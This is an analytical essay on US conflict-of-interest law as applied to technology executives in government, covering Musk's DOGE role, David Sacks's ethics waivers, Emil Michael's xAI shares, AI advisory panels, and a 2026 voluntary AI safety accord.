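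The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has authority over Tesla, which makes car loans, and over X, which was planning a payments service. In November 2024, Musk called for the bureau to be abolished. On the day Young and his colleagues gained access to its computer systems, Musk posted "CFPB RIP" with a gravestone. Court records show that Young received emails about canceling more than 100 of the bureau's contracts and laying off its staff. In March, Young asked whether officials were ready to carry out the layoffs if a judge allowed them.

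Young's disclosure form and the court records establish these facts, but it is less clear that he committed a crime. The criminal ban would treat Europa 100's interests as his own because he worked there, but the bureau regulates Tesla and X, not Europa 100. He also owned up to $15,000 of Amazon shares, which the bureau's employees may not hold. Ethics experts told ProPublica that working on the cuts while owning the shares was criminal, but a holding of that size appears to fall within the exemption for small stakes. The case under the impartiality rule is much stronger, because people would have good reason to doubt Young's judgment about an agency that his other employer wanted to abolish.

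A second DOGE aide at the bureau helped carry out layoffs while holding as much as $715,000 of shares that bureau employees are barred from owning. One expert called this a "pretty clear-cut violation" of the criminal ban. The White House replied that the aide "did not even manage" the layoffs and had until May 8 to sell. But someone can take a substantial part in layoffs without managing them. The aide's work at the bureau ended after ProPublica's reports.

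Even if Musk had recused himself from all matters involving the bureau, a man on his payroll would still have been helping to dismantle it. Recusal rules apply to each official separately, so they do little to limit a boss's influence when his staff already know what he wants.

### What courts and inspectors have found

DOGE has lost in court over privacy, but not over conflicts of interest. In October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that the federal personnel office had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE access to the records of tens of millions of people (Rogelberg, *Judge*, 2026). The government won another early case, over the Treasury's payment systems, when a judge dismissed it in September 2026 (Moore, *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended*, 2026).

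In a lawsuit over the closing of the foreign aid agency USAID, the plaintiffs argue that Musk used powers that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers. In February 2026 the court allowed their lawyers to question him under oath, according to *Judge Clears Way for Musk Deposition Over Dismantling of USAID* (2026), a press release from Democracy Defenders Fund, which is on the plaintiffs' side. If they win, it will be harder to maintain that he only gave advice, but a win would not show that he broke conflict-of-interest law. Private citizens cannot sue to enforce that law's criminal ban. Only the Justice Department can bring charges, and it reports to the president whom Musk advised.

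GAO asked about ethics compliance at DOGE and got few answers. It identified 206 people who worked on DOGE in the Executive Office of the President, at least 27 of whom were special government employees. The White House told GAO that DOGE staff got the same ethics training as everyone else, but provided no training records or financial disclosures. Nine other agencies supplied information on 64 people and produced disclosure reports for 38 of them. Some of the other 26 were on loan and may have filed with their home agencies. Officials never finished reviewing four of the reports.

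The auditors also learned that the Office of Government Ethics had asked the White House in March and April 2025 what it was doing about Musk's possible conflicts. The White House replied that it had improved its processes, and the ethics office considered the matter closed. The audit does not describe the improvements. This inquiry to the White House, Musk's own employer, is the closest thing to an official check on his recusals that has come to light.

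Inspectors general could have reviewed the agencies where DOGE worked, but Trump had dismissed many of them in January 2025. Others then lost staff to DOGE's cuts. The Treasury inspector general's office lost nearly a third of its workforce, according to a report by House Democrats described in Bloomberg Government's *DOGE 'Starved' Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026).

### Did Musk profit?

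Warren's staff calculated that Musk's net worth had risen by more than $100 billion since Election Day. They also noted that his companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from federal enforcement before Trump took office, and that many of those cases had since stalled or ended. Musk's critics now routinely cite both figures, though neither shows that he misused his job.

The $100 billion figure depends heavily on the starting date. Investors bid up Tesla shares after the election in November 2024, more than two months before Musk joined the government. By Bloomberg's estimates, his fortune peaked in December and was smaller when he left the White House than when he arrived. Investors may well have been betting that a friend of the president would get favors, but that doesn't show what he did in office.

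The $2.37 billion is a Senate Democratic staff estimate of what Musk's companies might have had to pay if every case had gone against them. It is a useful measure of how much Musk had at stake, which is what matters in judging whether he had a conflict of interest. To show that he got special treatment, one would also need to know how many cases the administration had dropped against other companies, since it was easing enforcement generally. Most entries in the list describe decisions by the president or an agency, with no evidence that Musk took part, and Warren's staff say that not every action they list broke the law. Some entries are unconvincing, such as the one that counts cuts to electric vehicle subsidies as a possible gain for Tesla, the country's largest seller of electric cars, because its competitors might suffer more.

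Musk's defenders reject the claim that he used his government role to enrich himself. He took no salary, and the White House said he had obeyed every applicable law. Musk said in February 2025 that people at SpaceX, not he, bid for its contracts, and that every contract it had won was by far the best value for the taxpayer. This defense has some merit. SpaceX was the world's busiest launch company well before Trump returned to office. Warren's list includes a Space Force launch contract worth up to $5.9 billion but omits that two competitors won more than $7 billion of work in the same competition. Tesla, on the other hand, clearly suffered. Protesters gathered at its showrooms, and its profit in the first quarter of 2025 was 71 percent lower than a year earlier, which weakens the claim that Musk went to Washington to make money.

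This is a good answer to the claim that he got rich from DOGE, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. An official who loses money on one company can still favor another, and heavy losses may give him more reason to. Working unpaid also kept his disclosure report confidential, which made his finances harder to see.

Musk's larger gains came after he left government. *Trump and Musk* (2026), a critical account by Democracy Defenders Fund, reports that over the next 17 months his companies won at least $10 billion in new government contracts and grants, and his wealth more than doubled. The contracts could explain only a small part of that increase. For most of that period he was a private citizen, so the criminal ban did not cover him.

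### Interests too broad for recusal

Recusal works well when a conflict is narrow. A scientist who consults for one drug company can leave the room when its products come up and still do the rest of the job. Musk would have had to recuse himself far more often. Public Citizen calculated that his companies had business before more than 70 percent of the agencies DOGE targeted. That count comes from an opponent, and a contract with one office does not create a conflict in everything a department does. But even if the true share were half that, recusal would have kept him out of much of his job.

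Under the ethics rules, an outside job conflicts with official duties if it would force someone to stay out of matters so important to their government job that they could no longer do it properly. The GAO audit includes the example of a part-time official whose company competes for federal contracts and who is being considered for a post with access to its competitors' data. Without a waiver or an exemption, that person could not do the new job while still working for the company. Musk's position was similar but involved several companies and many more agencies.

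His best legal answer is that much of DOGE's work was too general to count as a particular matter. This is probably right about a government-wide hiring freeze, but less convincing for canceling one regulator's enforcement contracts or deciding whose equipment the FAA should use. If it applied to nearly all of DOGE's work, he would have had almost nothing to recuse himself from, so the White House's promise would have meant little.

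Recusal also covers only official work, so a part-time official may still learn things in a personal meeting that competitors would want to know. In March 2025, Musk spent about an hour with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at the Pentagon, which buys billions of dollars of services from SpaceX. Lopez (2025) reported in *Defense Secretary Hosts Elon Musk at Pentagon* that officials described the meeting as a personal invitation unrelated to DOGE and said the two discussed innovation and "smarter production."

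Recusal alone could not have resolved Musk's conflicts of interest in his job at DOGE. He would have had to give up either a large part of DOGE's work or control of his companies.

Musk has since returned to government work. In September 2026, Hegseth named him co-leader of a three-person panel for Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of automated and AI-powered weapons. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, report that the study's recommendations could benefit both SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Anduril, the weapons company that Luckey founded. Three watchdog groups have sued, arguing that defense executives should not be shaping the military's priorities, according to Terrill (2026), in *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance*. The study is much narrower than DOGE, so listing the subjects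 Musk ought to avoid would be fairly easy, but the list would include much of what the panel is there to discuss.

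## Waivers and divestment

An official with too many conflicts of interest to stay out of every matter they affect can get a waiver and take part anyway, or give up the financial interest, which is called divestment. Many officials do both. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, sold many of his investments and got waivers that let him keep others. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sold his shares in xAI, but only after more than seven months in office.

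### What a waiver requires

The person who appointed an official can waive the criminal ban in section 208. The official must first describe the matter and disclose the whole financial interest. The appointing official must then conclude in writing that the interest is not large enough to be likely to compromise the integrity of the official's work. These steps must be completed before the official does any work on the matter, because a waiver cannot excuse work already done.

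Under the regulations, agencies are to consider the dollar value of the interest, its size relative to the official's other assets, how much discretion the official will have, how sensitive the matter is and how much the government needs the official to work on it. The regulations set no upper limit on the value of the interest, unlike the rules that exempt small shareholdings.

Agencies are supposed to consult the Office of Government Ethics, when they can, before granting a waiver, but they do not have to follow its advice. The White House counsel signed Sacks's waiver, so a lawyer who worked for the president decided whether the financial interests of the president's adviser were too large to allow one.

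Anyone may ask for a copy of a waiver, and the White House has posted some online. But a part-time official's financial report is usually confidential, so readers often cannot check the waiver's figures.

Members of advisory committees can get a different waiver, which requires only that the need for their services outweigh the potential conflict. That test is easier to meet because an agency can acknowledge a serious conflict and still let the member take part.

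### Selling and postponing the tax

An official who has sold her shares in a company can work on anything that affects it. But selling can be expensive, especially for someone who got shares in a startup early and would owe tax on nearly the whole sale price.

In 1989 Congress created the certificate of divestiture, which lets officials defer capital gains tax when they sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest. The Office of Government Ethics can issue one to an official who needs to sell. If he puts the proceeds into Treasury securities or a diversified fund within 60 days of the sale, he owes no tax on the gain until he sells the new investment. Suppose he paid $100,000 for his shares and sells them for $10.1 million. At the top federal rate of 20 percent, he would normally owe $2 million, but with a certificate he can invest the full $10.1 million. If he holds the new investment until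 he dies, his heirs may never pay tax on that gain. Henry Paulson sold nearly $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares under this rule when he became Treasury secretary in 2006.

An official who sells before receiving the certificate loses the tax benefit. Special government employees cannot get a certificate, although as part-timers they are the most likely to have outside interests.

The Office of Government Ethics publishes certificates of divestiture under the officials' names. Shares in private companies take more work to divest, because officials often own them through another company and have to find a buyer themselves. The office's *Certificates of Divestiture for Conflicting Property Held in a Legal Entity* (2025) is a guide for agencies handling certificate requests for property held this way.

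### Blind trusts

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages an official's assets without telling the official what they are. The trustee gradually sells the original assets and buys others, until the official no longer knows which decisions would affect his wealth. This works well for ordinary listed shares, which a trustee can replace within days.

A blind trust works badly for the founder of a private AI company. If he puts a third of the company into a trust, he knows exactly what the trust owns. Under US law, the original assets therefore still count as the official's own until the trustee tells him that they are gone or almost worthless. Until then, the founder would still have to stay out of matters affecting his company. That could take a long time, because the trustee may need the other shareholders' consent to sell and may find no buyer at a reasonable price. South Korea,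 which relies more on blind trusts for officials' shares, requires the trustee to sell what the official put in.

Even listed shares can cause trouble when the owner has a personal connection to the company. Senator Bill Frist, whose family helped found the hospital company HCA, kept HCA shares in blind trusts. In June 2005 he told the trustees to sell them, shortly before the price fell. Regulators investigated and took no action, but he evidently knew enough about the trusts' holdings to order the sale.

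### The crypto waiver

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology startups. The press reported in December 2024 that the incoming administration had scaled back his planned role because he did not want to divest from Craft or go through Senate confirmation. He wrote on X that he would spend half his time guiding policy in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. As a special government employee, he could remain a partner at Craft, but then the firm's investments, as well as his own, could disqualify him.

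Sacks and Craft first sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was Sacks's own, according to Weiss (2025) in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. They kept stakes in some private companies, including BitGo, which stores digital assets for institutions, and Lightning Labs, which makes payment software for Bitcoin.

On March 5, 2025, the White House counsel, David Warrington, waived Sacks's conflicts in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry," according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. Because it was limited to matters of "general applicability," the waiver let Sacks work on rules for the whole industry but did not let him work on a contract or an investigation involving one of Craft's companies. The Lever called it a blanket waiver,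 which is a fair description for crypto policy but not for all government action affecting a particular crypto company.

Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the White House's reasoning in a May 2025 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The White House acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments but concluded that this was acceptable because his remaining stakes in private crypto companies came to less than 3.8 percent of his total investment assets. He also had money in an S&P 500 exchange fund and a venture capital platform that held digital assets or might buy them later.

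Judging a holding by its percentage of someone's assets favors the very rich, because a small percentage of a large fortune can still be a lot of money. Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, put Sacks's net worth at about $2 billion. If his investment assets were close to that, 3.8 percent of them would be about $76 million, compared with $19,000 for someone with $500,000 in savings. Without a waiver, an official working on rules for an industry may hold at most $50,000 of its publicly traded shares.

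The White House's reasoning is somewhat persuasive, since a billionaire is less likely than most people to bend policy for a small part of his fortune. But $76 million is a lot of money to almost anyone, and under the regulations agencies should consider the dollar value as well as the percentage. Warren complained that the public could not verify the White House's claims because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not available.

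Much of what Sacks kept was hard to sell, which helps explain why he kept it. This does not reduce the conflict, because an investor who can't sell depends on how the industry does over the next few years, and Sacks was helping to decide that.

### How temporary was the job?

The White House also relied on the fact that part-time officials serve only temporarily. In a September 2025 letter, Warren and seven other members of Congress questioned whether this was still true of Sacks (Senator Warren's office, 2025). They pointed out that 167 business days had passed since the inauguration and asked for a list of the days he had worked. A colleague had reportedly said that Sacks had "no intention of leaving."

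Half of 167 is about 84, so if Sacks was splitting his weeks evenly, he was well below the 130-day limit. But a full year has about 260 business days, so an even split would use up the whole limit, and part of a day counts as a whole one. His plan was therefore legal only if he did almost no government work on his days in Silicon Valley. The White House said it counted only the days on which he worked as the AI and crypto adviser. That is the right method, but outsiders could not check the count.

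According to a Revolving Door Project profile, Sacks stepped down in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. Craft exited its investment in BitGo in 2026, according to the same profile, so the firm still owned part of the crypto company in July 2025, when Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on dollar-backed digital tokens.

### "Over 99 percent" and more than 400 companies

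The White House posted a second waiver, covering AI, in June 2025. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in companies that build foundational AI models or run huge data centers, such as xAI and Meta. He also sold his Amazon shares. These sales removed the most obvious conflicts, because federal AI policy directly affects such companies. As with the crypto waiver, the White House had to conclude that his remaining holdings were too small to be likely to affect his work.

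Sacks's side said that he had sold, or was selling, over 99 percent of the holdings that could cause a conflict. But the New York Times reviewed his investments in November 2025 and found that he and Craft still had 449 investments with ties to AI and 20 in crypto, according to SFist's *Trump's SF AI and Crypto Czar David Sacks Apparently Enriching Himself* (2025).

Both figures could be correct, because one measures value and the other counts companies, but that can't easily explain the whole difference. If Sacks had owned $200 million of AI investments and sold 99 percent of them, the remaining $2 million, spread over 449 companies, would come to less than $4,500 each. Venture firms usually put far more than that into a startup, even allowing for the large share of Craft's money that belongs to its clients. The two sides probably also mean different things by an AI company. The 99 percent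 makes sense if it refers mainly to companies like xAI and Meta, whereas the Times also included companies that sell software built on AI.

Craft's investments include Replit, an AI coding startup, and the weapons company Anduril. Companies like these don't build frontier models, but federal policy still affects them. A startup that sells AI software benefits from having one set of rules to follow instead of fifty. By 2025 most software startups were using AI in some way, so the broader definition covers nearly everything a firm like Craft would buy. It is also closer to what a conflict-of-interest rule should cover, which is any company that a policy would make more valuable.

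### A pardon in advance?

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She thought they lacked rigorous analysis and were meant to let Sacks profit from his position. On NPR (2025), she compared them to an advance presidential pardon.

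The comparison is accurate about the effect, since prosecutors cannot charge an official for work that a valid waiver covers. But Congress wrote waivers into the law, and presidents of both parties have used them, so getting one is not in itself suspicious. Her criticism of the analysis is stronger, because the White House relied heavily in the crypto waiver on a percentage that outsiders couldn't check. Her claim about the waiver's purpose is harder to support. The White House may have wanted to let Sacks profit, or it may have wanted his advice and accepted that he might profit.

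Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at "substantial cost" to himself, so the job had lost him money. He is probably right about the investments he sold, because as a part-timer he could not postpone the tax on any gains, and AI companies became much more valuable after he sold. But his critics object mainly to the investments he kept, and his losses on xAI do not show how those performed.

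He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found that he had no conflicts of interest among Craft's investments. The documents seem to contradict this. The White House wrote in the crypto waiver that the decision was its own to make after consulting the ethics office, and an official with no conflict would not need a waiver.

The main defense of Sacks is that he knows the industry. Shontell argues that the country is better off with an experienced AI investor than with legislators who do not understand the technology, and that some benefit to Sacks and his friends is probably "a small price to pay." She also wants radical transparency and no special treatment, which is more than the White House provided. Her argument fits the waiver for advisory committees, under which the government weighs an expert's usefulness against the conflict. The White House had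 to meet a stricter test. It could consider Sacks's usefulness, but it still had to find that his interests were too small to be likely to affect his work. Selling his AI investments also would not reduce his knowledge of AI.

None of this shows that Sacks made policy for his own benefit. KQED's *How Trump’s AI Czar Is Benefiting From Policies He Sets* relays the Times's finding that he helped shape policies that benefited him and his friends in technology, but a policy can benefit an official who would have supported it anyway. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that Sacks had pushed for, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order could help hundreds of Craft's companies, but OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had also lobbied for it, and many people with no AI investments agree that one national standard would be better. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief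 strategist, opposed the order and told NPR that he worried more about Sacks's judgment than about Sacks's conflicts of interest.

### Emil Michael's xAI shares

Michael was chief business officer at Uber until 2017. While there, he joined the Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon on business practices, according to Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* (2026). He is now the under secretary of defense for research and engineering and helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force. Unlike Sacks, he is a full-time, Senate-confirmed official, so he could get a certificate of divestiture.

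In March 2025 he signed an ethics agreement, which the Office of Government Ethics (2025) published. He promised to stay out of any particular matter that he knew would directly and predictably affect his finances. He held his xAI shares through an entity called KQ Partners, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Michael reports xAI shares worth between $500,000 and $1 million |
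| May 2025 | He takes office |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon selects xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools |
| December 18, 2025 | He receives a certificate of divestiture for his xAI shares |
| December 22, 2025 | The Pentagon announces a further agreement with xAI |
| January 9, 2026 | He sells the shares for between $5 million and $25 million |
| June 2026 | He sells his shares in Perplexity, an AI search company |

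Officials disclose the value of their assets in ranges, so outsiders cannot calculate his exact gain. The smallest possible gain is $4 million, if the shares were worth $1 million in March and he sold them for $5 million. The largest is $24.5 million, if they went from $500,000 to $25 million. IBTimes UK reported a gain of $24 million, which is close to the top of the range and is not an established figure.

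These numbers also do not measure Michael's profit, because they leave out what he originally paid. It is unclear whether all of the increase came while he was in office. Investors' valuation of xAI roughly tripled, from about $80 billion in March 2025 to about $230 billion in January 2026, but his reported holding grew at least fivefold. He may have used an out-of-date price in March, or his stake may have changed in some other way.

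The Pentagon's business can account for little of the gain, because the July contract was worth at most $200 million, a tiny amount for a company of that size. As with Sacks's percentage, though, the legal test is whether Michael took part in decisions that affected his shares, however small the effect.

### Was the delay a violation?

Michael did not commit a crime by owning the shares, but without a waiver he had to stay out of every contract with xAI and every choice between it and its competitors. The exemption for small shareholdings did not apply because xAI was private.

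The July decision is the weaker part of the case against Michael. The Pentagon office that awarded those contracts did not yet report to him, and it also chose three of xAI's competitors. The department put that office under him in August. By December he was in charge of the department's AI work, and the new agreement was with xAI alone, putting its models on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon announced the agreement four days after Michael received a certificate to sell his xAI shares because of the conflict. He still owned the shares at the time.

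Richard Painter, the former Bush ethics lawyer, said that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defense official keep AI stock while working on AI. He thought the risk of breaking criminal law would be very high. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that Michael had complied fully with all ethics laws and regulations and that any claim to the contrary was false. The department did not answer more detailed questions.

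Both men could be right. If Michael handed every xAI decision to someone else, the arrangement was unwise but legal. The dates show that he had a serious conflict but not what part he played in either agreement, and without knowing that, nobody can say whether he broke the law.

The tax rule may explain some of the delay. If Michael had paid roughly what the shares were worth in March 2025, the certificate let him postpone between about $800,000 and $4.9 million in federal tax. He had a reason to wait for it, because he would have lost that benefit by selling before December 18, but he could have asked for a certificate when he took office. A private stake also takes time to sell, and he completed the sale about three weeks after the certificate arrived.

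There is no public record of who bought the shares. A buyer seeking a favor from an official could overpay, and outsiders would struggle to detect this because a private company's shares have no daily market price. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but the possibility is a weakness of relying on private sales to resolve conflicts.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose and did not think a supplier should decide what that included. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026) describes Michael as taking a leading role in the talks with Anthropic's chief executive,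 Dario Amodei. At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

Michael had sold his xAI shares by then. If he took part in talks with Anthropic before January 9, that would be more troubling, because he would still have owned shares in xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic for Pentagon work.

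He kept his Perplexity shares throughout the public dispute. He had served on the company's board, and when he took office he reported owning between $2 million and $10 million of its stock, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon's Biggest Champion of Blacklisting Anthropic Has a Few Million Reasons*, which drew on reporting by The Lever. The article raises the possibility that the shares influenced him.

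Michael's financial ties to Perplexity are weak evidence of a motive. Perplexity had no direct contract with the Defense Department. It competes with Anthropic for some customers, but it also offers Anthropic's models to its own users, so damage to Anthropic would not clearly help it. A lawyer would have trouble showing the direct and predictable effect that the criminal conflict-of-interest ban requires. Hegseth and Trump took the same position as Michael, and he may have believed that the military should decide how to use what it buys.

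Separately, Michael appeared to have a conflict of interest because he was leading the government's side against one AI company while he owned millions of dollars of shares in a competitor. The impartiality rule required him to consider whether people would question his fairness, and many would have.

Anthropic sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. The case was about whether the government had unlawfully punished the company for its stance, so it could not settle whether Michael had a conflict of interest. He sold his Perplexity shares in June, about a year after taking office and more than three months after the dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis.

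## Advisory bodies and the argument from expertise

Sacks and Michael held government jobs, but most AI executives who help shape policy never take one. They sit on a committee that meets a few times a year, or talk to officials privately, while still running their companies. American law has separate rules for outside advisers, and these rely more on openness than on recusal.

### What the law requires

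The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the president or an agency sets up an advisory group that includes outsiders. The group must have a charter, announce its meetings, hold them in public, keep minutes and let people see its papers. Its members' points of view must be "fairly balanced", and the government must guard against improper influence by any special interest.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act has large gaps. An agency can close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets, and subcommittees that report to a parent committee can generally meet in private. The act also exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. A federal appeals court read that exemption broadly in 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, whose critics said industry executives had effectively been members. The court held that outsiders can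 take part in a group's meetings without bringing it under the act, as long as they have no vote or veto over the group's decisions.

Balance is harder to enforce than openness. President Reagan filled a cost-cutting commission with business executives, and an appeals court ruled in 1983 that this was balanced enough because the commission's job was to apply business methods to government. In 2020 a judge ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. Both courts compared the membership with the task, so a president can defend a one-sided panel by defining its task narrowly.

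The ethics rules for a committee member depend on whose opinion the government wants. If an agency wants a member's own judgment, it appoints her as a special government employee, and the criminal conflict-of-interest ban applies to her. If it wants to hear an industry's position, it appoints a "representative," who does not owe the government independent judgment and is not covered by the ban. The Office of Government Ethics tells agencies to look at what the member is there to do. A representative speaks for her industry and uses "we" to refer to it. A member who works in the industry but whom the agency chose for her own knowledge is not a representative.

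Suppose the Commerce Department sets up a committee on chip exports. A lobbyist could sit on it as the chip industry's representative and argue for looser rules. An Nvidia engineer whom the department chose for her knowledge of chips would have to give her honest opinion, even if it reduced Nvidia's sales. The lobbyist faces fewer ethics rules because everyone on the committee knows he speaks for the industry and can discount what he says. That works only if another member speaks for the other side, so balance matters most for members who serve as representatives.

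Special government employees on these committees also get an exemption that other part-timers do not. They may advise on rules for a whole industry even if their employer is part of it, provided the rules would not affect that employer differently from its competitors. The exemption covers a member's job but not her shares, so it is more useful to a salaried scientist at a drug company than to Mark Zuckerberg, whose interest in Meta consists almost entirely of shares. He would need a waiver to advise on any particular matter that directly and predictably affected the company.

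Four bodies that have brought in people from AI companies show how much the legal form matters.

| Body | Members from outside government | Ethics status | Open to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | 15 commissioners under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, including executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | Federal employees by statute, serving part-time | Only after a lawsuit |
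| Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, 2024–2025 | Most of its 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Apparently representatives | No |
| The Army Reserve's Detachment 201, from June 2025 | Four technology executives, with careers at Palantir, Meta and OpenAI | Reserve officers, who generally count as special government employees while on training duty | No, because it is a military unit |
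| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, members named in March 2026 | 13 so far, including Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Sergey Brin | Normally special government employees | Yes, with exceptions |

### Schmidt's commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop the technology for defense. Eric Schmidt, who chaired it, still owned billions of dollars of shares in Google's parent company. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each had an executive on the commission while the companies were competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The commission had no say over that contract, but it advised on how much the government should spend on technology that its members' companies sold.

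The commission met in private for more than a year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued in 2019, and the commission argued that neither the freedom of information law nor the advisory committee act covered it. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that both did. After his second ruling, in June 2020, the commission began to hold public meetings.

In its final report in March 2021, the commission called for $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026, support for American chip factories and tighter controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Congress wrote many of the commission's proposals into law, and in 2022 it approved subsidies for chip factories, as the commission had recommended.

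CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. He had filed financial disclosures, but the public could not see them. This was a serious conflict of interest, and the lawsuit did not address it, because open meetings do not reveal what the chairman owns. It is much less clear that his investments changed the advice. Members of both parties wanted to compete with China, so an official with no shares might have signed the same report, and export controls cost some American technology companies a good deal of money.

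### A safety board and four lieutenant colonels

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Homeland Security to create a board on the use of AI in power grids, airports and other critical infrastructure. The order relied on a law that lets the department's secretary exempt its committees from the advisory committee act. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced the members in April 2024. He deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The members included civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor. The department called the members "representatives from a range of sectors," which suggests they had the looser ethics status, although it may not have meant "representatives" in the legal sense.

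Critics objected that the companies were being asked to supervise themselves. The board's main product, a framework it developed with the department, partly answered this objection. Published in November 2024, it recommended separate duties for cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators, but all of them were voluntary. This was a modest result for a group with so many chief executives, and far less than Schmidt's commission achieved with a membership that was less balanced on paper. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked Biden's order and dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees.

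In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer. They were to spend about 120 hours a year advising on how to adopt commercial technology. Because they give advice as officers and not as a committee, the requirements for public meetings and balanced membership do not apply to them. The Army said it would keep them away from projects that could benefit them or their companies.

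That promise is difficult to check. Palantir is one of the Army's main software suppliers, and seven weeks after Sankar's commissioning the Army announced an agreement with the company worth up to $10 billion. The agreement mostly combined existing contracts, and nothing suggests that he had a part in it. But serving in uniform gives an executive regular contact with his company's customers, and 120 hours is long enough to learn what they want to buy next, which executives from rival suppliers have to find out in other ways.

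### The president's science council

*Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) as the only outside group whose job is to advise the president on science and technology policy. Trump re-established it in January 2025 but named nobody to it for 14 months. In February 2026, members of Congress wrote to its co-chairs, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, asking for transparency about the council (Foushee, 2026).

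Twelve of the first thirteen people Trump named to his science council were business executives or investors. The thirteenth, the physicist John Martinis, won a Nobel Prize in 2025 and has his own quantum computing company. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* put the corporate members' combined wealth at more than $900 billion. Biden's council had 28 members apart from its chairs, and 19 of them were academic researchers. Trump can still appoint up to 11 more people, so the mix could change.

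Companies have always had seats on the council, but Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found that earlier presidents usually chose chief technology officers and heads of research. Of the seven industry members in Trump's first term, only two were chief executives. The minutes of a Biden-era meeting, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), list William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, among those present. Nvidia's member is now Huang, who runs the company and owns a few percent of it.

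The members' interests go beyond AI models. R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026) notes that Bob Mumgaard's fusion company stands to gain from data centers' growing demand for electricity. Jacob DeWitte, who heads the nuclear company Oklo, and his family held about 21.5 million of its shares, worth some $980 million in March 2026. Marc Andreessen's venture firm has at least 125 AI companies in its active portfolio, including OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project.

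Council members can make broad recommendations, such as more spending on research, regardless of what they own, because these recommendations are not particular matters. Much of the council's normal work is of this kind. Its next assignment, which came from a group that Trump set up in October 2026, is narrower.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In August 2026 the White House met with the leading AI companies and agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of new models. Officials kept the text private, which made smaller AI companies unhappy, according to the full headline of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. They had reason to be unhappy, because a company that helps set a review process knows what the reviewers will look for, while its competitors have to guess.

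The accord that Trump and six companies' leaders signed on September 29 was at least public. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks on frontier models:

- controls inside the company that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
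- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

Banks organize their risk controls similarly, and a company that did all this properly would be safer than one that did not. But nobody outside the company can make it comply. Trump called the accord "morally binding." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start," while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

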